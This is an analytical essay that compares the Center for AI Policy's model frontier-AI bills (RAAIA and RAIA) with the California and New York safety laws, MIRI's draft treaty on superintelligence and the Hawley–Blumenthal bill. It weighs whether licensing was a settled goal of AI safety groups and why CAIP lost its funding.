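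| Criminal penalties | Up to 25 years in prison | Announcement doesn't mention any |
| Emergencies | Moratorium, seizures and other powers | Government intervention, with compensation for innocent parties |

RAIA's $1 billion threshold was a big concession. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and costs $2 an hour. Performing 10²⁴ operations would take about 694,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.4 million, so $1 billion would buy roughly 700 times as much computation. These prices are only illustrative, but RAIA would evidently have exempted many developers whom RAAIA would have required to register and run monthly tests. The gap for permits is harder to measure, because RAAIA's permits depended on what a model could do as well as how close it was to the frontier.

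Several of the changes answered complaints about the first bill. RAAIA would have scored data centres on their customer checks, cybersecurity and protection against theft. RAIA set minimum standards for all three, which is close to what Mowshowitz had asked for. Outside audits, which the agency could have demanded under RAAIA, became central to RAIA. The exemption for narrow AI addressed the argument over weather models. Compensation in emergencies appears to be new, since neither Mowshowitz nor Chilson mentions any in RAAIA.

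It is less clear whether RAIA kept training permits. CAIP's announcement describes only permits for deployment, and in it Green-Lowe complains that companies can "deploy any AI model regardless of the danger". This suggests that RAIA dropped the requirement to get approval before training, but the announcement may simply not mention it. If CAIP did drop it, the change was more than a detail, because a deployment permit comes after the model exists, when thieves could already steal it or it could already have escaped. RAAIA had asked developers to plan for both.

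The evidence on criminal penalties is similar. In 2024 CAIP listed "civil and criminal liability" as a key provision. A year later it listed only "liability reform", which it explained in terms of damages. CAIP had at least stopped promoting prison terms. That doesn't prove it took them out of the bill, and a permit rule needs some penalty for people who ignore it.

The surviving provisions were a federal office devoted to frontier AI, permits before deployment, security rules for hardware, civil liability and emergency powers. CAIP kept them after a year of criticism and after President Trump had returned to office with a much less favourable attitude to AI regulation. If CAIP had included the permit rule only to trade it away, it could easily have dropped it by then.

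In the earlier example, a group's first draft left a reader with a probability of one-third that it held a permit rule as a settled goal. Suppose she thinks that a group with that goal would keep the rule in a second draft with probability 0.8, and a group without it with probability 0.4, perhaps because reusing old text is easy. Her new probability is

(1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 1/2.

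These numbers are also invented, and they apply only to deployment permits. For training permits, the second draft should shift her view in the opposite direction, if at all. Critics who treated RAAIA as one fixed programme missed this difference, though in fairness, Chilson wrote before the second draft existed.

### A minimum demand that CAIP would take in parts

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) said from the start, in its *Model Legislation* (2024), that it hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of RAAIA, and it offered to help them adapt it. But in a letter to *Reason* that July, CAIP's director, Green-Lowe, urged Congress to pass RAAIA itself, and quickly. The two statements are compatible, since an author can want a whole bill passed and still be glad to see someone use part of it. Even so, anyone who defends RAAIA as merely a template has to explain the letter.

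In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) concedes that RAIA was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress, but calls it "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. On the same page, CAIP says that every step towards these policies is a step in the right direction. It offers to work on compromise bills or on a small part of RAIA, and directs offices that want something easier to three "bite-sized" policies in its 2025 action plan.

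This flexibility does not show that RAIA was an opening bid. A minimum demand is the opposite of an opening bid, because it asks for the least that would meet its author's purpose, but its author may still accept less.

Suppose an engineer tells a town that it needs a six-metre sea wall to survive the worst storms. The council offers four metres. She accepts, because four metres will stop ordinary storms, but she keeps asking for the other two. A builder who wanted a four-metre contract might also have asked for six, expecting the council to bargain him down. He would accept four metres and ask for nothing more. Because both make the same request and accept the same offer, the council can only tell them apart by what they do afterwards.

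The engineer's position makes sense only because a lower wall still does some good. If anything under six metres were useless, she ought to turn down a lower wall unless she thought the town would add to it later. CAIP called every step worthwhile, so it evidently thought partial measures would help. Its claim must therefore be that smaller bills would reduce the danger, but not by enough.

The builder could also say that six metres was the minimum. Anyone can call a demand a minimum, and hagglers often do. But a haggler wouldn't normally announce on the same page that he would take much less, because the other side would then have no reason to offer more than that. CAIP's openness about compromise is therefore some evidence against the opening-bid theory. It is weaker evidence than it would be in a real negotiation, because CAIP had no votes to trade and may have been trying to interest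 anyone it could.

CAIP also said it didn't mind whether its name appeared on the resulting bills. A group that publishes drafts mainly to please its donors would want the credit, so this offer is also weak evidence against that explanation. It would be stronger evidence if an office had accepted it.

The word "minimum" only partly helps people who defend CAIP against Chilson. If RAIA was the least CAIP would accept, CAIP might have wanted more, and the draft could understate its aims. The statement also implies that any part of RAAIA that CAIP left out of RAIA wasn't part of the minimum as CAIP saw it in 2025. If CAIP dropped training permits, then either it had asked for more than it needed in 2024, which would make the permits something like an opening bid, or it had changed its mind about what was needed, which would make them a working proposal. In neither case were they a settled goal,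 unless CAIP dropped them only because it lacked the votes.

Some of RAAIA's choices may have come from a plan by a company called Gladstone AI, which is another reason for caution about whose aims the bill expressed. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a page dated March 11, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) says the bill corresponds to "Line of Effort 4" in Gladstone's 284-page action plan. CAIP praised Gladstone for consulting more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories, but added that it didn't necessarily agree with everything in the plan. CAIP doesn't say which choices, if any, came from it, and "corresponds to" could mean that CAIP wrote the bill to carry out that part of the plan or that it noticed the resemblance afterwards. The version of the page for the April launch no longer mentions Gladstone.

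### Whether either draft found a sponsor

RAAIA had no sponsor in Congress when CAIP released it, but a web article, *The Dawn of Regulation*, described it as a bill that the Senate had just unveiled under the leadership of Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Gary Peters. Unlike Chilson, the article wrongly treated a model bill as a pending one.

RAIA seems to have done no better. CAIP's 2025 page names no sponsor for it and still offers the text to any office that might want to use part of it.

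Members of Congress introduced other bills on the same dangers. One that senators introduced in December 2024 includes a finding that the government may lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier AI. Green-Lowe had made much the same argument for emergency powers that April, but so had many others, and nothing in the finding indicates that it came from CAIP.

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 has more in common with RAIA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists Obernolte as the member introducing it, so unlike CAIP's drafts, it had a sponsor. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a federal official would license independent organisations to verify what the largest developers were doing, and companies that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. RAIA had also relied on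 independent auditors, but outside auditing was a common proposal by 2026, so the resemblance is poor evidence that anyone borrowed from CAIP. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section is less strict than a permit rule, since developers could release a model as soon as they published a report on its capabilities and risks.

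## Whether the drafts spoke for other AI safety organisations

CAIP included permits in its 2024 and 2025 drafts, which suggests that it wanted them. In those years, other AI safety groups sponsored two bills in California and helped with a third in New York, and none of the three would have required a permit. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Chilson had already criticised for wanting a worldwide shutdown, published a draft in November 2025 that goes far beyond RAAIA.

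### Three state bills without permits

Chilson attacked both RAAIA and Senate Bill 1047, but different groups backed the Senate bill. In California an outside organisation can formally sponsor a legislator's bill. The California Senate's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a committee analysis of an early version, lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on economic policy.

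Analysts for a California Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". They clearly liked the bill, but anyone could check that claim against the text. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (written as thezvi), developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it and undergo yearly audits. If a developer broke the rules and harm followed, it could owe 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a $200 million training run, those penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. Early versions also exposed developers to perjury charges for some false statements, but Wiener removed that provision in August 2024. The bill then won 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence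 Models Act* (2024), but Newsom vetoed it.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with Senate Bill 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action again sponsored the bill, this time with the Secure AI Project, which works on state AI safety bills. In July, Encode AI (2025), as the youth group now calls itself, welcomed amendments that drew on advice from a state working group on frontier AI. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill at that stage required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and protected employees and contractors who reported risks.

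A later California Assembly analysis lists what the sponsors gave up before the final vote. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost their protection, and risk assessments of models that companies use only internally became confidential. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Newsom signed the bill that September. The final text of SB 53 is a poor guide to what the sponsors wanted, since they had accepted less than they asked for. SB 1047 is a better guide because they wrote it before they learned from the veto what Newsom would refuse.

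Of the three, New York's RAISE Act comes closest to a permit rule. The Secure AI Project worked closely with the bill's sponsors. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text the legislature passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Under the passed text, a company that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models would have to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also couldn't release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

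Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under RAIA, the company would have to persuade a federal office to permit the release. Under the New York text, the company would decide for itself whether the risk was unreasonable. If it went ahead, the attorney general could sue for up to $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation, but would have to persuade a judge to stop the release.

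### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require its approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted.

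RAAIA also set a threshold at 10²⁴ operations, but it would have required registration and testing above that level, whereas MIRI would forbid the training run. At the illustrative prices used earlier for RAIA, a run big enough to need the coalition's approval could cost as little as $14,000. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times MIRI's limit.

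The coalition would also track AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor. The draft would also make some AI research illegal, which is probably its most startling part. Scher and colleagues argue that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 0.4 × 10²⁴ after two, which is under the limit. A cap on computation would therefore stop working unless the research stopped too. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

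Unlike most drafters, Scher and colleagues state the purpose of their text. They hope it can serve as "an end goal for AI governance", admit that the political will for it doesn't exist, and describe smaller steps that governments could take first. So there is little need to guess whether the ban is a settled goal. MIRI wasn't the first to draft such a ban. In 2023, the year before CAIP published RAAIA, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

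In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support for it. The signers were a much larger group than MIRI, and some had no other connection with AI safety. But signing the statement didn't commit anyone to supporting chip inspections or limits on research.

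### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that some critics saw as a permit requirement. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require anyone who developed a model using more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violators would owe at least $1 million a day.

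Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* says the bill would require developers to submit their models for "testing and approval", and quotes Dean Ball calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". *Review* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, says instead that the department would get no power to regulate developers, although the penalties would make the bill a regulatory scheme in practice.

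The blogger is right about the text. The department would have to test models and give developers a report on the risks, but nothing in the bill expressly lets it refuse a model that does badly. A company that had cooperated fully could apparently receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. Ball still has a point, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests. If officials kept asking for more data, a company might not know whether it had complied and might wait months rather than risk the fines.

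Within 360 days the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. Its staff would draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Here the senators went further than CAIP. Green-Lowe had used nationalising all advanced AI as an example of the overreaction that carefully written emergency powers could prevent.

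### Comparing the demands

The row for the RAISE Act describes the text that the legislature passed.

| | Backers | Permits | Hardware tracking | Emergency powers | Criminal penalties | Audits | Disclosure | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA and RAIA | CAIP | Yes | Yes | Yes | In RAAIA; RAIA's announcement mentions none | On request in RAAIA, required in RAIA | To the government | Separate CAIP draft |
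| SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | No | Duties on cloud companies | No | Perjury, later removed | Yearly | Public | Yes |
| SB 53 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action; Anthropic also supported it | No | No | No | No | No | Public | Employees |
| RAISE Act | Secure AI Project | No, but a ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | No | No | No | Public | No |
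| MIRI's draft | MIRI | Above 10²² operations, with a ban above 10²⁴ | Yes | Power to disrupt violators' projects | Legal bans on some research | Inspections | To the coalition | Programmes to encourage reports |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Two senators | Compulsory testing before release | Proposals due within a year | Options, including nationalisation | No prison terms | Government testing | To the government | No |

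The only demand all the documents share is that developers disclose information about their most powerful models, and they differ on whether the public or only the government should see it. Among the groups in the table, only CAIP and MIRI asked for permits. The superintelligence statement's only entry in the table would be a ban stricter than any permit.

### Was CAIP's draft the mild version?

Critics can grant all this and reply that a mild bill doesn't prove mild aims, since its drafters may have asked only for what they thought they could get. Green-Lowe came close to saying that CAIP had done this. In an appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025, he wrote that CAIP didn't push for a ban on superintelligence research because its policies were "already as intense as we can make them while still getting Congress to listen". When CAIP's staff raised a ban or a pause,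 he said, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended.

He wrote that a global moratorium would probably do more good than audits if governments could enact and enforce it. He also told readers who favoured a moratorium that RAIA would help them, because it would give the government a list of the country's data centres, which it lacked, and the staff to use it, so that officials could order a pause quickly if they wanted to. An opponent could fairly call this a plan to create the means to order a pause first and argue about using it later. One person who commented on the appeal complained that AI safety lobbyists tend "to never say what we actually mean" so that they can get into the right meetings.

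Together with MIRI's draft and the superintelligence statement, this makes CAIP's bills look like the moderate wing of a movement that wants to stop frontier AI. That argument is better than the one Chilson made in 2024, and it is partly right, because CAIP's drafts did understate what Green-Lowe thought would work best. He also wrote that CAIP was "not advocating for a pause", but he could still have preferred one.

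The argument works less well for the other groups. If the sponsors of SB 1047 privately wanted permits, California's legislature was about as friendly a place to ask as they could have hoped for, and it passed their bill by a comfortable margin. Yet they asked for audits and published protocols. They may have foreseen that Newsom would object, and he did veto the bill, so this is only modest evidence that they didn't want permits. But the commenter who complained about evasive lobbyists didn't name any.

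MIRI also disagrees with CAIP about whether to license frontier AI at all, not just about how strict the rules should be. Scher and colleagues discuss licensing as one of several approaches proposed by others, and reject it. They argue that nobody, "including regulators", knows how to make very advanced AI safe, so an official who issued a permit for it would be guessing. MIRI would still have the coalition approve smaller training runs, to check that nobody was using forbidden methods. But a company that wanted to build the next frontier model could get a permit from CAIP's proposed office and never from MIRI's coalition, so the two drafts can't both represent the movement's programme.

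Shared money and staff do connect the organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor that supports work on catastrophic risks, funded CAIP, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. Green-Lowe mentions two colleagues who had worked for the Center for AI Safety. Thomas Larsen, CAIP's co-founder, commented on an early version of MIRI's draft, although Scher and colleagues warn that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse it.

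These ties make it likely that the groups worry about the same dangers. They are a poor guide to whether a group wants permits, because the same donor funded CAIP, which asked for them, and two sponsors of SB 1047, which didn't. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that his own grantees often push for different policies and sometimes for nearly opposite ones. He also said that frontier AI companies need substantial regulation, so his grantees' disagreements may lie within limits he finds reasonable. Habryka, a forum user, replied that publicly criticising Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main partner, could cost a group its grant. If so, donors may narrow the public debate a little, but they evidently haven't narrowed it to one bill.

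The Hawley–Blumenthal bill suggests that people outside the movement can want something like a permit too. CAIP can't take much credit for that, because the two senators published a one-page framework calling for licensing before RAAIA appeared, in September 2023. Their support makes CAIP's idea look less extreme than Chilson suggested, but it isn't evidence of what AI safety organisations want, because neither senator speaks for any of them.

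### Why CAIP ran out of money

When Green-Lowe wrote his appeal, CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year to pay ten people and had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 he had asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI and two individuals for money, and none of them gave anything. CAIP soon closed. *AI Policy Weekly #77*, its newsletter, reports that during CAIP's "last normal week" a staff member finished estimating what its model legislation would cost to carry out. Since staff kept working on the bill while CAIP was shutting down, they probably believed in it.

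The donors who declined to fund CAIP may not have disagreed with the bill. Disagreement would be good evidence that CAIP didn't speak for the movement, since donors have more influence over the movement than almost anyone, but Green-Lowe reported that none of them gave him a specific criticism. Some said that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding. At least one major donor told him that it considered how much good a group's laws would do and how close they had come to passing. A donor who used that test could like RAIA very much and still decline to fund it if it hadn't come close to passing.

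There were plenty of other possible reasons. Larsen had left in the spring of 2024, and Green-Lowe came to think donors had read too much into the departure. People familiar with the funders mostly blamed CAIP's own mistakes, especially hiring too quickly and lacking some technical skills. CAIP's tax status let it lobby freely but made donations non-deductible and kept many foundations from giving. One commenter thought hostile press coverage of AI safety's wealthy backers might have frightened donors off. Another suspected that some donors had money in AI companies and didn't want to slow them down, but admitted to not being confident.

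Muehlhauser had written in November 2024, before these refusals, that the fact of a refusal "says nothing about why we declined to fund them". That is slightly too strong, as an example with invented percentages shows. A reader might start out thinking it equally likely that the donors, as a group, accepted CAIP's policies or rejected them. Because donors turn down most applicants, she might expect any one of them to refuse CAIP 80 percent of the time if the group accepted its policies and 95 percent of the time if it didn't. One refusal would raise the probability that the group rejected the policies from 50 to 54 percent, and eight independent refusals would raise it to 80 percent. But these refusals weren't independent, because some donors relied on what other people told them, and all of them were looking at the same troubled organisation. On these assumptions, the probability is somewhere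 between 54 and 80 percent, and probably nearer 54.

Of the organisations that refused, MIRI is the least likely to have done so because it thought RAIA went too far, since MIRI wanted to go much further. It may have thought audits and permits wouldn't help enough, or it may just have needed its money for its own work.

Critics of the bill replied to Green-Lowe on the forum. One called it too prescriptive because it wrote numbers such as 10²⁶ operations into the statute while the technology was changing fast. Green-Lowe answered that the bill let the new office's administrator update the technical thresholds. The critic replied that the methods of regulation could also become outdated. Mowshowitz had made almost the opposite complaint about RAAIA, that it left officials too much discretion. Neither critic rejected federal oversight of frontier AI, and the first presumably wanted officials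 to set the thresholds.

The same critic caught an error Green-Lowe had made about a bill on synthetic DNA that CAIP had endorsed, and Green-Lowe admitted it. His account of CAIP's achievements deserves similar caution. He said three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, but he wouldn't name the offices, so nobody can check which of CAIP's ideas they took.

Other organisations' response to the model bill is better evidence than the refusals. According to Green-Lowe, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy concentrated on more moderate measures, such as funding for the federal standards agency. He called CAIP one of very few organisations "able and willing to openly advocate for mandatory AI safety standards". He was asking for money, which gave him good reason to make CAIP sound unique, and critics would point out that "openly"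 leaves room for groups that might have shared the aim privately. But after CAIP closed, its former staff knew of no other advocacy group that was still developing a comparable bill. The full text was online and free to use, and CAIP had said it didn't need the credit. If permits had been a settled goal across the movement, another group would probably have taken up the bill. Several people did tell a former employee that they would like to see a successor to CAIP, so the idea kept some support.

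### What has become law

In May 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that binding rules of any kind for American developers were at the very edge of what Congress would discuss. By the end of that year, California and New York had both enacted some. To that extent the law has moved towards CAIP's drafts, since developers must now do some things that used to be voluntary.

Legislation has hardly moved towards the provisions that alarmed Chilson. Neither state requires a permit before release, and neither bill included hardware tracking, emergency powers or prison terms when the legislature passed it. The FRONTIER Act in Congress has no permit rule either, and it had not become law by the start of December 2026.

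CAIP changed its position on whom to regulate more than the legislatures did. RAAIA would have covered developers who spent about a million dollars on a training run. CalMatters reports that California's law applies only to companies that make at least $500 million a year, and the New York text covered only those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. By April 2025, before either became law, CAIP had rewritten its bill to exempt anyone who spent less than $1 billion.
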